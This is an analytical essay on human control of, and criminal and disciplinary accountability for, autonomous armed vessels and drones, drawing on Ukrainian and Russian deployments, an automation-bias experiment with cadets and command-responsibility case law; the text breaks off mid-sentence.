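A captain who can't watch the vessels must rely on their test results. Suppose engineers show the software *n* fishing boats and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below three in *n*. They would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000, at that level of confidence. Even then, the result applies only to the test conditions, and an enemy who learns how the software recognises missile boats will try to disguise them.

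Testing parts separately may also miss failures that arise when they work together. Jeans, reporting for Reuters in August 2025, described a US Navy demonstration off California in which one drone boat stalled and another, built by a rival company, ran into it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the sea. A person with direct knowledge of both accidents blamed human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

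Twelve vessels can interact in 66 pairs, not counting larger groups. McGeehan warns that decentralised machines may behave in ways nobody designed, but adds that people surprise their commanders too. But a captain has usually known a lieutenant for months and has some idea what kind of surprise to expect.

### Choices that others have already made

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, where it picks its final target using earlier training, for instance in recognising propane tanks. Whoever assembled the training images therefore decided what kinds of object the drone would attack. The person who launched it could choose the petrol station but may have had no say in what the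 drone looked for there.

The patrol captain is in a similar position, because engineers chose the images of missile boats and perhaps also the firing threshold. A later software update can invalidate what the captain has learned about how the vessels behave.

Software further up the chain can narrow the captain's choice too. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, argues that people pay too much attention to the drone and too little to the programs that direct it. These programs combine reports from many sensors, track who is flying what, and assign tasks. Ukraine's is called Delta, and Russia is building an equivalent called Svod.

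If a program of this kind sends the captain a ranked list of contacts, with a vessel already matched to each, the captain can approve or reject the entries but doesn't see the contacts the program left out or the reasons for the ranking. CSIS expects such software to select and engage targets without a human before long. Well before that, an officer may lose much of the choice while still approving each entry.

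### Following the machine's advice

A human who simply agrees with a machine's decision adds little by reviewing it. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine *automation bias*. The opposite fault, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues tested for both in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Their experiment recorded what the cadets did, unlike surveys of officers' trust in machines, which record opinions.

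Each cadet looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. The cadet did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, which had a limit of seven or ten seconds and hid parts of the aircraft. In most rounds, the cadet answered and then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep the first answer or change it.

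Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people who had done the same task in 2022. They came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, and all were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
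| Did not take correct AI advice, share of rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates are about double the raw ones because they cover only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. Their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public). The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference.

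The figures for rejected advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they counted cases in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But with 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and the published total is 516. The count therefore seems to include nearly all of these rounds, even those in which a cadet was right from the start and had nothing to change. If so, the 44% figure greatly overstates how often cadets distrusted good advice.

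The comparison has other weaknesses. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and the public answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets differed from the public in more than their training, so the experiment can't show that training made them more careful. It also measured only how often people acted on bad advice, not how often they missed something because the machine raised no alarm, which is the error a supervisor of 12 vessels is most likely to make. The task took 12 minutes, while a watch lasts for hours. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people over-rely more on machines that are nearly always right, which suggests that a reliable system could make its supervisor less alert by the third week.

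People can also do harm by overruling a machine. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result.

Still, the cadets' error rate allows a rough comparison of over-reliance with overload. A supervisor who reviews a third of the decisions and wrongly accepts 8.3% of the bad ones among them would catch about 31% of all errors. At the public's rate of 18.2%, the supervisor would catch 27%. At the cadets' rate, but with a link that works half the time, the supervisor would catch just 15%. On these numbers, a navy would gain more from a better link or fewer vessels per officer than from further reducing a careful officer's error rate.

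### What Ukraine and Russia have fielded

CSIS estimates that drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and most still need a lot of people. A typical strike by one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, takes three to six. Besides the pilot, one person watches the sensors and the jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive and a commander decides whether to attack. At that rate, the captain's 12 vessels would need 36 to 72 people. The shortage of operators is therefore a reason to automate, as is the jamming that *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes on both sides.

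Automation has mostly started with the last seconds of a drone's flight, when jamming is most likely to break the link. A human picks the target, and the drone steers itself through those seconds. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) reported in January that both armies were fielding such drones. Some Ukrainian units also use small swarms. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes a crew of three that typically runs three drones, although the software has worked with 25. The operator sets the zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the video, and can abort, while the software works out when each drone should attack.

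In mid-2026 CSIS judged that nobody had yet fielded a drone able to carry out a whole mission by itself, though it also wrote that Russia was "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The Zaporizhzhia strike in July removed much of the doubt about autonomous target selection. Investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. The drones carried Nvidia minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each and held readable code listing the kinds of target. This evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the strike is portrayed, but reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other wrecked drones. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the deaths in the strike were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

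Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and some Russian designs can find, select and hit a target without an operator, according to a later issue of Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026).

Ukraine's former defence minister said the country is testing systems in occupied Crimea that choose their own targets. A Ukrainian drone developer described a test in which drones had full authority to kill, but according to Small Wars Journal (2026), Ukraine has not confirmed the test and officially fields no such drones. The journal also reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the last-second guidance its forces use.

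People still choose where and when these drones go, and pilots still fly most strikes. Ukraine's sea drones were mainly remote-controlled as of August 2025, but President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). A month-long silent patrol by 12 armed vessels would go well beyond these systems, mainly because the vessels would be on their own for much longer.

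### Control kept before launch

All these mechanisms reduce control during a mission. Somebody still decides beforehand whether to send the machines, where, when and for how long, and jamming cannot undo those decisions.

Human decisions about where to send a drone can matter more than anything the drone does. In Zaporizhzhia, according to The Insider, a drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, before reaching its chosen target. Three people died because someone had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Even a drone that recognised propane tanks perfectly would have put them in danger.

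The captain can estimate the effect of moving the patrol. In waters where it meets 200 fishing boats instead of 2,000, the expected number of wrong shots falls from two to 0.2, and the chance of at least one falls from 86% to 18%. The stricter firing threshold in the earlier example also reduced that chance to 18%, but it let more missile boats through. Moving the patrol avoids this problem as long as the missile boats also have to pass through the new area.

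Live supervision could do about as well, but only under good conditions. An officer who saw every proposed shot and wrongly accepted 8.3% of the bad ones would reduce the expected number of bad shots from two to 0.17. If the officer could review only one shot in three, as in busy periods, the number would be 1.4. If the link were also down half the time, it would be 1.7. A captain who expects poor communications should therefore put most of the effort into choosing the area and the dates.

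But decisions made before launch are based on average conditions, and they go out of date. They can reduce the number of fishing boats in the area, but they don't protect a missile boat that has just picked up a drowning crew. The fishing fleet may follow the fish into the new patrol area in the second week, or the two governments may sign a truce. In each case the captain needs to learn of the change and act on it, and the silence prevents that.

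Shorter missions give the commander back some control. Suppose the captain replaces the 30-day patrol with six five-day patrols, reads the logs after each, and keeps the vessels in port after finding a wrong shot. The expected number of wrong shots then falls from two to about one. However, the navy uses more fuel, loses days to travel, and leaves gaps that a missile boat could slip through.

The captain also has to hold these powers personally, but in many navies the captain would not hold them. The admiral may have fixed the area, the dates and the silence, and the engineers may have set the threshold, so the captain decides only whether to launch. If the admiral has ordered the launch as well, the captain commands the vessels but has very little control over them, even before they sail.

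## When is a commander criminally liable for an autonomous system?

Command responsibility requires effective control, so a captain who has given up most control over 12 vessels may be harder to convict than one who kept it. Nobody appears to have tried a commander for what an autonomous weapon did. Lawyers therefore argue from cases about human troops. In several of those cases, the commander had lost contact with his men or said he had.

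### The rule for human subordinates

Two treaties contain the modern doctrine, the older of which is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Under *Article 86* (ICRC, 1977), a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew of it, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen, if they failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. Article 87 also requires commanders to make sure their troops know the rules, and to stop and report breaches.

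The other is the Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. To convict a military commander under article 28, the prosecutor must prove that:

- forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime that the court can try, such as a war crime
- the commander knew or "should have known" that they were committing it or about to
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities for prosecution
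- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Courts differ on what a commander must have known to be liable. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, explain that judges at the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether the commander had "reason to know", meaning that some warning had already reached him. ICC judges have read "should have known" as a duty to seek information. A commander at the ICC can be guilty through negligence, even though the subordinates' own crimes usually require intent.

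Judges also disagree about what the commander is guilty of. Article 28 makes commanders responsible for the crimes of their forces. In its 2005 judgment on the Bosnian commander Sefer Halilović, the Yugoslavia tribunal instead treated the offence as the commander's own neglect of duty. This difference matters when the subordinate is a machine, because it is easier to argue that the subordinate's state of mind is irrelevant if the offence is neglect.

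The United States has ratified neither treaty and normally tries its own personnel under its military code. But American judges did much to create the doctrine of command responsibility, starting in Manila in 1945.

### Commanders who had lost contact

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944, less than two weeks before American forces landed. Over the following months, Japanese troops murdered tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. An American military commission tried him on the charge that he had failed to control his troops and so permitted their atrocities. His lawyers argued that American attacks had cut his communications and scattered his units. The commission sentenced him to death, the Supreme Court refused to intervene by six votes to two, and the US Army hanged him in February 1946.

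Justice Frank Murphy dissented. As he paraphrased the charge, the victors had done everything possible to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his men, had succeeded, and now condemned him for lacking that control. He objected that nobody had accused the general of ordering the crimes or even of knowing about them. Murphy's argument would help the captain if an enemy jammed the vessels, but it helps much less on the silent patrol because the captain's own side chose the silence.

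Scholars still dispute whether the commission applied strict liability, which requires no fault. Those who think it did point out that it never clearly found that Yamashita knew of the crimes. Their opponents argue that it required fault, because it reasoned that a commander may be liable where atrocities are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them. The Vietnam War revived the argument, and Parks, in *Command Responsibility for War Crimes*, complained that some people were reasserting theories that courts had already rejected. The commission's reasons are too brief to settle the matter, but the case is weak authority for strict liability because the Supreme Court described the duty as taking measures within the commander's power and appropriate in the circumstances.

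In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg rejected strict liability more plainly, in the High Command case against Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb and other senior German officers. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law-Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) reproduce their reasoning, which supporters of mission command would welcome. The judges held that modern war is highly decentralised and that a high commander cannot follow every detail. He may assume that "details entrusted to responsible subordinates will be legally executed". He is guilty only if he committed "a personal dereliction", meaning that the crime traces directly to him or that he neglected supervision so badly that it amounted to acquiescence.

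A captain would struggle to apply that assumption to machines, because it covers only "responsible" subordinates. A lieutenant knows the law, can refuse an unlawful order and risks prison for obeying one. The captain can at most assume that the vessels will perform as they did in tests under similar conditions.

The 1971 court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina depended on what he knew about his company's killing of hundreds of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai in March 1968. According to a summary on Digital History, a University of Houston website, the prosecution argued that Medina had a duty to intervene once he knew of the killings. The defence replied that he had stayed with his command post west of the village, learned what was happening too late, and then ordered a ceasefire. Colonel Howard, the military judge, told the panel that it could convict Medina of failing to intervene only if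 he had actually known. The panel acquitted him. The Army's field manual, also on Digital History, set a wider rule that covered what a commander "should have" known through reports or other means. Medina had been on foot near the village and in radio contact with his platoons, so a captain ashore who hears nothing for 30 days would have a far easier defence under Howard's rule.

Jean-Pierre Bemba sent his Congolese militia into the Central African Republic in 2002, where its members murdered, raped and pillaged while he mostly stayed in Congo. ICC judges convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years, but the appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of commanding troops remotely in a foreign country. As Buchan and Tsagourias summarise the appeal, shortcomings in a commander's response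 count only if they were serious, the commander was aware of them, and he had the authority and practical means to correct them. The majority also accepted that a commander may consider how a measure would affect operations, and need not take every conceivable step.

That reasoning would help a captain who kept radio silence because transmitting would have exposed the vessels to attack. But Bemba's appeal was mainly about how well he had investigated crimes after hearing of them. The reasoning would help less if the captain could have brought the vessels into port every five days and read their logs.

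### Whether a vessel can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias think an autonomous weapon can be a subordinate. They write about cyber weapons such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet is a fair parallel to a silent patrol because its senders could not reach the network it was on. In Buchan and Tsagourias's view, a commander's relationship with such a weapon "resembles and replicates" the one with soldiers. Both work inside a system through which the commander plans, directs, monitors and corrects them, by technical means in the case of weapons.

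Spadaro (2023) argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that an autonomous weapon cannot be a subordinate, because effective control is a relationship between people and differs in kind from control over a tool. Article 87 covers members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control, and a vessel is neither. Commanders can replace, withdraw and restrict any weapon, including a missile, so having these powers over an autonomous system does not make it a subordinate. She cites a study in which Dutch defence personnel attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone, but adds that their impression does not change a weapon's legal status.

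The trial judges in Bemba listed ten signs of effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias think most of them apply to machines, while Spadaro thinks they apply largely to humans. The result for the captain is mixed. The captain holds the official position, gives the orders, controls the weapons and can send the forces out. The captain also keeps some of the power to withdraw them at any moment, because the vessels can still receive a recall, but cannot check during the silence that they follow orders. Other signs, such as promoting the subordinates or sharing their ideology, make no sense for a vessel. The judges offered the signs as indications, not requirements, so a few that don't fit are weak evidence against effective control.

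Spadaro argues that a captain who cannot discipline an autonomous vessel or send it to court lacks effective control over it, so the two are not superior and subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the Bemba trial judges defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining and holding back, and that a commander does this by patching a defect or withdrawing the weapon. Their argument seems stronger, because the usual test is the ability to prevent *or* punish, and a captain who cannot punish a vessel can still prevent some of what it does.

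Buchan and Tsagourias accept that effective control becomes doubtful when a weapon acts too fast to supervise or works where its commander cannot reach it. A captain who keeps a constant link to the vessels would then meet this element of the doctrine, while one who sends them out in silence may not, so giving up more control would make it easier to avoid liability. Buchan and Tsagourias try to avoid this result by arguing that the duty to control continues after launch, and that reasonable commanders would not use a weapon where they have no control over it. But that makes the decision to launch the fault. According to ICC pre-trial judges in Bemba's case, a commander must have effective control at least when the crimes are about to happen. On day 20 of the patrol, the captain can still send a recall signal but has no reason to do so.

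### Who commits the underlying crime?

Command responsibility also requires a crime by the subordinate. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and Spadaro argues that a machine cannot form intent, so it commits no crime for which its commander could be liable. She adds that if a weapon's autonomy prevents its human operator from having the required intent or knowledge, the operator commits no crime, and the operator's superior is not liable under this doctrine either.

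Buchan and Tsagourias offer two replies. The first is that a machine can have a kind of knowledge, since it recognises circumstances through its sensors and its code links actions to results. The second, which they prefer, is that the prohibited act is enough without a guilty mind. They compare the machine to a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. The soldier has an excuse, but the killing remains wrongful, and a commander who failed to prevent it is still liable. (A killing in self-defence is justified, and so is not wrongful.) They add that a commander must step in before a crime is complete, often without knowing who will commit it or what that person is thinking. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine always lacks a guilty mind.

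The fishing boat is a problem for both replies. If a lieutenant had honestly mistaken it for a missile boat, the lieutenant would have committed no war crime, because under article 32 of the Rome Statute a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it removes the required intent. The captain would therefore not be liable for one through command responsibility. If the vessel has knowledge of the kind Buchan and Tsagourias describe, the result is the same, because the vessel classified its target as a missile boat. If the act alone is enough, the captain may be liable for the vessel's mistake but not for the same mistake by a lieutenant. One could answer that the captain must still have been at fault, but the captain may have been just as much at fault for trusting a poorly trained lieutenant.

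So the vessel's lack of a guilty mind matters less here than the debate suggests. It matters when a person in the vessel's place would have been guilty. Suppose the crew of an enemy missile boat stop their engines and wave a white flag. A lieutenant who saw this and fired anyway would commit a war crime. A vessel whose settings have no category for surrender would also fire, but nobody aboard would be guilty.

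### What the captain should have known

If a court did accept the vessels as subordinates, the commander's liability would depend largely on their test records and earlier faults. Buchan and Tsagourias give examples of warnings that a commander should act on: a weapon picks the wrong target in an exercise, a technical report or newspaper reveals a defect, or an update that would help the weapon identify civilians has not been installed. A commander cannot plead ignorance of the technology. But nobody can expect a commander to foresee every way a learning system may react to new surroundings, and a commander who assesses the evidence reasonably but gets it wrong is not guilty.

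If the engineers tested the software only on foreign fishing boats, a reasonable captain would have asked how it performs on local ones. If instead they tested it on 3,000 images of local boats and it made no mistakes, the captain has a good defence, even though that result can't rule out one or two wrong shots in a month. The remaining risk gives the captain reason to foresee accidents, but article 28 of the Rome Statute requires reason to foresee crimes.

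Spadaro thinks the operator and the superior may both go unpunished for a system's first malfunction, but that it puts them on notice. The superior may then have to stand the system down until it is fixed. Because the 12 vessels share their software, a wrong shot by one puts the captain on notice about all of them.

Radio silence delays the captain's notice of wrong shots. If two occur at random times within a 30-day patrol, the captain learns of both only when the vessels return. If the vessels instead return every five days, the two shots would fall on different trips in five cases out of six, and the captain would learn of the first in time to prevent the second. Under a "reason to know" rule, a captain would benefit from having arranged to receive no reports. A "should have known" rule gives such a captain less protection, because a prosecutor can ask why the captain didn't arrange to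 find out.

A court could demand only measures within the captain's power. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest testing the weapon, protecting it from tampering, limiting where and when it operates, giving it a list of protected targets and supervising it live. If the admiral imposed the silence and the engineers determined how the software behaved, the captain could not have taken several of these measures, but could still have asked for different orders.

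Causation may be easier to prove for machines than for people, because no human decision comes between the captain's failure and the shot. The judges in Bemba's case disagreed about the test for causation. Some asked whether the crimes would have happened without the commander's failure, three required a high probability that the crimes would not have happened if he had done his duty, and two of the appeals judges saw no need for a causal link. If the captain could have moved the patrol to the quieter waters of the earlier example, a prosecutor could argue that nine in ten of the errors would not have happened, which would probably satisfy the high-probability test.

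### The proposal for "digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that judges adapt the doctrine without a new treaty. They focus on decision-support software, which recommends targets to people. Their main examples are two Israeli systems used in Gaza, Lavender, which scores individuals by their likeness to known militants, and Gospel, which identifies buildings as targets. They want courts to treat such software as a "digital subordinate". A commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to ensure proper design and testing, and the duty to supervise would mean monitoring the software and questioning its recommendations. The humans responsible for the system would face discipline. Developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders, because each influences which targets the software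 proposes.

This would stretch the concept of effective control a long way. A procurement officer who bought the vessels' software cannot recall the vessels. Buchan and Tsagourias, who are generous about treating machines as subordinates, hold that influence, however strong, is not control. They would include a programmer outside the chain of command only in exceptional cases, where the programmer makes the final programming decisions and the commander relies on those decisions without question. They exclude manufacturers and the officials who authorised the weapon.

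The proposal is also hard to apply to the patrol. Scharf and Bazzy would discipline humans partly because decision-support software does not decide autonomously. But the vessels choose their own targets, and at sea they fire without approval from an analyst or operator.

Some of Scharf and Bazzy's own examples seem to need no new doctrine. In late 2023, Israeli forces used an AI tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, from his phone calls. Officers approved a strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed more than 125 civilians. Whether or not that was a crime, people made the decision knowing the expected harm, and existing law would let a prosecutor examine what they knew. Lavender is a harder case. According to press reports that Scharf and Bazzy cite, it was wrong about up to one person in ten, and analysts often spent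 about 20 seconds on each name. The patrol's software would do worse at the original setting, since about one engagement in six would hit a fishing boat.

Spadaro opposes this extension of the doctrine. She thinks it would make whoever is nominally in control liable for negligence whenever a machine causes harm, and so widen the gap between what commanders did and what courts punish them for. Her reading of present law fits the treaties best. Buchan and Tsagourias's argument depends on treating the offence as neglect of duty, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of article 28. Scharf and Bazzy openly want judges to change the law, so their proposal should be judged as reform.

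### Prosecuting the launch itself

A prosecutor can avoid the question of whether the vessels count as subordinates by charging the captain with the attack and treating the vessels as the weapon. A captain who programs them to sink fishing boats is guilty in the same way as someone who fires a gun. The case is harder when the captain wants no civilian harm but knows that the software makes mistakes.

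Under article 30 of the Rome Statute, most crimes require intent and knowledge. It is enough to know that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the ICC's appeals judges, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, took this to mean virtual certainty. The earlier example allows a rough comparison, if errors are independent and each patrol meets 2,000 fishing boats:

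| Error rate per fishing boat | Patrols | Expected wrong shots | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 200 | 1 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

A captain who sends out one patrol at the original setting is not virtually certain that it will hit a fishing boat, though the admiral who orders three patrols comes very close to that certainty. Notice of an earlier fault does not make the captain virtually certain either. If the vessels made one mistake among the last 2,000 boats, the best estimate of the error rate is one in 2,000, and the chance of another mistake on the next patrol is about 63%.

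Even near-certainty that somebody will be hit by mistake may not be enough to convict a commander, because the crime is making civilians the *object* of an attack. Any long bombing campaign will almost certainly include mistaken strikes, but that does not mean its planners intend to attack civilians. Judges can, however, infer intent from the choice of weapon. In 2007 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader who had ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb. The judges reasoned partly that the rockets could not hit particular military targets from that range. At an error rate of one in 200, the vessels would hit about ten fishing boats for every 9.5 missile boats. A court might well conclude that a captain who knew this did not care which they hit. At one in 1,000, that inference would be much weaker.

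It is a separate crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. But this crime was written to address harm to people near a military target, and it fits poorly when the target itself is a mistake.

Many of these cases would be easier to prosecute if recklessness were enough. A reckless captain sees a serious risk to fishing crews and takes it without good reason. Additional Protocol I lists grave breaches that a person must commit "wilfully", and Spadaro notes that the ICRC interprets the word in its commentary to include recklessness. But the ICC excluded recklessness from its general standard in Lubanga's trial. A national court that follows the commentary could therefore treat a launch as a crime when the ICC would not.

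Scharf and Bazzy try to lower the standard through accessory liability instead. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory for helping to supply the weapons that a group used to attack the village of Bogoro. Scharf and Bazzy argue that an officer who knowingly deploys a risky system likewise contributes to the crimes of a "digital co-perpetrator". They prefer this to strict liability, which some scholars have proposed, because they think serious crimes should involve moral fault.

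Katanga's case gives them little support. The provision the court used covers contributions to a crime by a group of persons acting with a common purpose, and the accessory must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends the crime. The patrol involves no such group, since software is not a person and the navy is not trying to sink fishing boats. Buchan and Tsagourias also quote the judgment for the strict view of intent, under which it must be "nigh on impossible" for the accused to imagine that the result will not follow.

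### A human subordinate who misuses the vessels

Ordinary command responsibility still applies when a person uses a machine to commit a crime. Suppose a technician on the captain's staff wants to drive the fishing fleet out of the strait and secretly adds fishing boats to the list of targets. If an autonomous vessel then sinks one, the technician has committed a war crime. If the captain learned of the change before launch and ignored it, or should have discovered it, the captain is liable too. A captain who learns of it only afterwards must report the technician for prosecution.

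Spadaro thinks command responsibility remains useful here. It can require a commander to train operators in how a system works, how it may fail and how to shut it down. It can also require the commander to restrict where and when operators use the system, and to obtain reports after attacks. These duties concern people, so they don't depend on calling a weapon a subordinate.

Command responsibility applies to the technician's superior, the captain, only because the technician acted on purpose. If the technician had mistyped a number in a settings file, there would have been no war crime for the captain to prevent. Likewise, if the captain launches the patrol in good faith, there is no subordinate's crime for which the admiral can be held responsible, even if the admiral knew more about the software's faults than the captain did. The admiral would then be liable only through a direct charge.

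Engineers at a private company are even harder to prosecute. Spadaro explains that a prosecutor would have to show that their work was causally linked to the crime and connected with the armed conflict. They may have written the code years before the war began, when the law of war did not apply to them.

### Outcomes that stay unpunished

The results for different versions of the patrol would probably be these, under the Rome Statute as the ICC reads it:

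| What happened | Who is criminally liable |
|---|---|
| Tests were sound, and a vessel mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat | Nobody |
| Two vessels react to each other in a way nobody predicted, and sink a ferry | Nobody |
| An engineer sets the firing threshold carelessly | Nobody |
| The captain relaunches unchanged software after one wrong shot | Probably nobody, though a court that accepts recklessness might convict |
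| The captain knows that about half the shots will hit fishing boats | The captain, if judges infer intent |
| A technician targets fishing boats, and the captain ignores it | Both |

A change of command creates another gap. Suppose a new captain takes over on day 15, and the logs later show that a technician's deliberate change led to a sinking on day 10. International courts have generally refused to hold commanders liable for failing to punish crimes committed before they took command. Buchan and Tsagourias think this undermines the doctrine, and would require new commanders to repress past crimes too. Even under the present rule, a new commander who sends the same vessels out again with the same settings risks a direct charge.

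The state may have broken the law even when no individual is guilty. Those who plan an attack must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapon. Spadaro points out that failing to do so is not in itself an international crime, but that the state can be responsible for it. The fishing crew's families might have a claim for compensation through their own government, while the captain might face at most a court-martial for negligence or the loss of the command.

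## How do armed services hold commanders to account without a crime?

A navy can relieve a captain of command without proving a crime, and before an investigation has established what went wrong. On 11 February 2026, the American destroyer USS *Truxtun* collided with a supply ship in the Caribbean, slightly injuring two sailors. Eleven days later, an admiral relieved the destroyer's captain, citing "a loss of confidence". The cause of the collision was still under investigation, according to the U.S. Navy's announcement, *Navy Relieves USS Truxtun Commanding Officer* (2026). Navy Times' *Navy fires commanding officer of USS Truxtun following collision with supply ship* (2026) describes the phrase as a blanket explanation the service generally uses when it dismisses senior leaders.

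The captain of the 12 vessels could lose command in the same way, even if no court would convict anyone for the attack on the fishing boat.

### What "absolute" responsibility covers

*The Commanding Officer* (2002), a chapter of the U.S. Navy's regulations, makes a commanding officer's responsibility for the command "absolute" unless a competent authority has relieved the officer of it or other regulations provide otherwise. The officer may leave subordinates to carry out the details, but remains responsible for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the whole command. The same rule applies to the civilian masters of the Navy's support ships.

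The Army's rule, described earlier, is similar, but Pyle (2019), in *The Culture of Command*, considers the Navy's version the most absolute of any American service. Pyle, a commander in the Navy's legal corps, traces it to captains who sailed with their orders and had to make decisions far from any higher authority. Strict accountability therefore developed alongside very loose control from above, which seems to make it suitable for a silent patrol. However, those captains were aboard their ships and out of contact only with their admirals, whereas the captain of the 12 vessels is out of contact with the vessels themselves.

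The regulations also describe a commanding officer's authority as "commensurate with his or her responsibility". That is roughly true on a destroyer, where the captain can change the course, the watch and the standing orders at any hour. It is much less true when a captain is responsible for an autonomous weapon but an admiral ordered radio silence and engineers set the firing threshold.

Harbour pilots are a useful comparison, because they know the waters better than the captain and usually come from outside the ship's chain of command. The Navy treats a pilot as "merely an adviser", so the captain still answers for the ship, except in the Panama Canal, where the pilot has control of the ship's navigation and movement. The software on a silent patrol is more like the canal pilot, because the captain has no chance to overrule it.

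### Court-martial, non-judicial punishment and relief

An American captain can face three main sanctions, and the easiest to impose can be enough to end a career.

| | Court-martial | Non-judicial punishment | Relief for cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Navy must prove | A specific offence under the military code, beyond reasonable doubt | An offence under the code, to a lower standard and without the rules of evidence | No offence; a superior must have lost confidence in the officer |
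| Who decides | A military judge or a panel of service members | A senior commander | A senior commander |
| What the officer can lose | Liberty, pay and commission | Some pay, and a punitive letter on the record | The command, and usually any further career |

*In Search of Accountability at Sea* (Junge, 2018) explains that Navy leaders prefer non-judicial punishment to a trial because trials are expensive and the captain may be acquitted. Junge, a Navy captain who has commanded a ship, points out that a trial also gives the accused more protection, including an impartial decision-maker. Service members can normally refuse non-judicial punishment and demand a court-martial, but the military code denies that choice to anyone attached to or embarked in a vessel. It is not obvious whether an officer commanding unmanned vessels from shore is "attached" to them.

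Relief for cause is formally a decision about who should command from now on, so an admiral can relieve an officer before an investigation ends. The officer may still find it hard to distinguish from punishment.

### The Kennedy and the Belknap

After a collision in 1975, the Navy tested in court how far "absolute" responsibility extends. The cruiser USS *Belknap* ran into the aircraft carrier USS *John F. Kennedy*, and the collision and fire killed seven of the cruiser's crew and put the *Belknap* out of service for years. The investigator recommended a court-martial for the officer of the deck, who was in charge of the cruiser's movements, but only a letter of reprimand for its captain, Walter Shafer. A court-martial convicted the officer of the deck but treated the conviction as punishment enough.

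The Navy tried Shafer anyway, on two charges of violating regulations and three of dereliction of duty, and he was acquitted of all five. According to Junge, the case established that the article making a captain's responsibility absolute is "a guideline for performance", not an order that courts can enforce with criminal penalties.

After the prosecution failed, Admiral James Holloway, the head of the Navy, wrote to every flag officer and commanding officer. He insisted that a captain's responsibility was as absolute as ever, but that it was "not a test for measuring the criminal responsibility" of an officer. To convict, a prosecutor had to show that the captain had personally broken a specific provision of the military code. An acquittal cleared the captain of the crime but did not reduce his responsibility as commanding officer.

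Junge found three more captains whom the Navy court-martialled for operational decisions between Shafer's trial and 2018:

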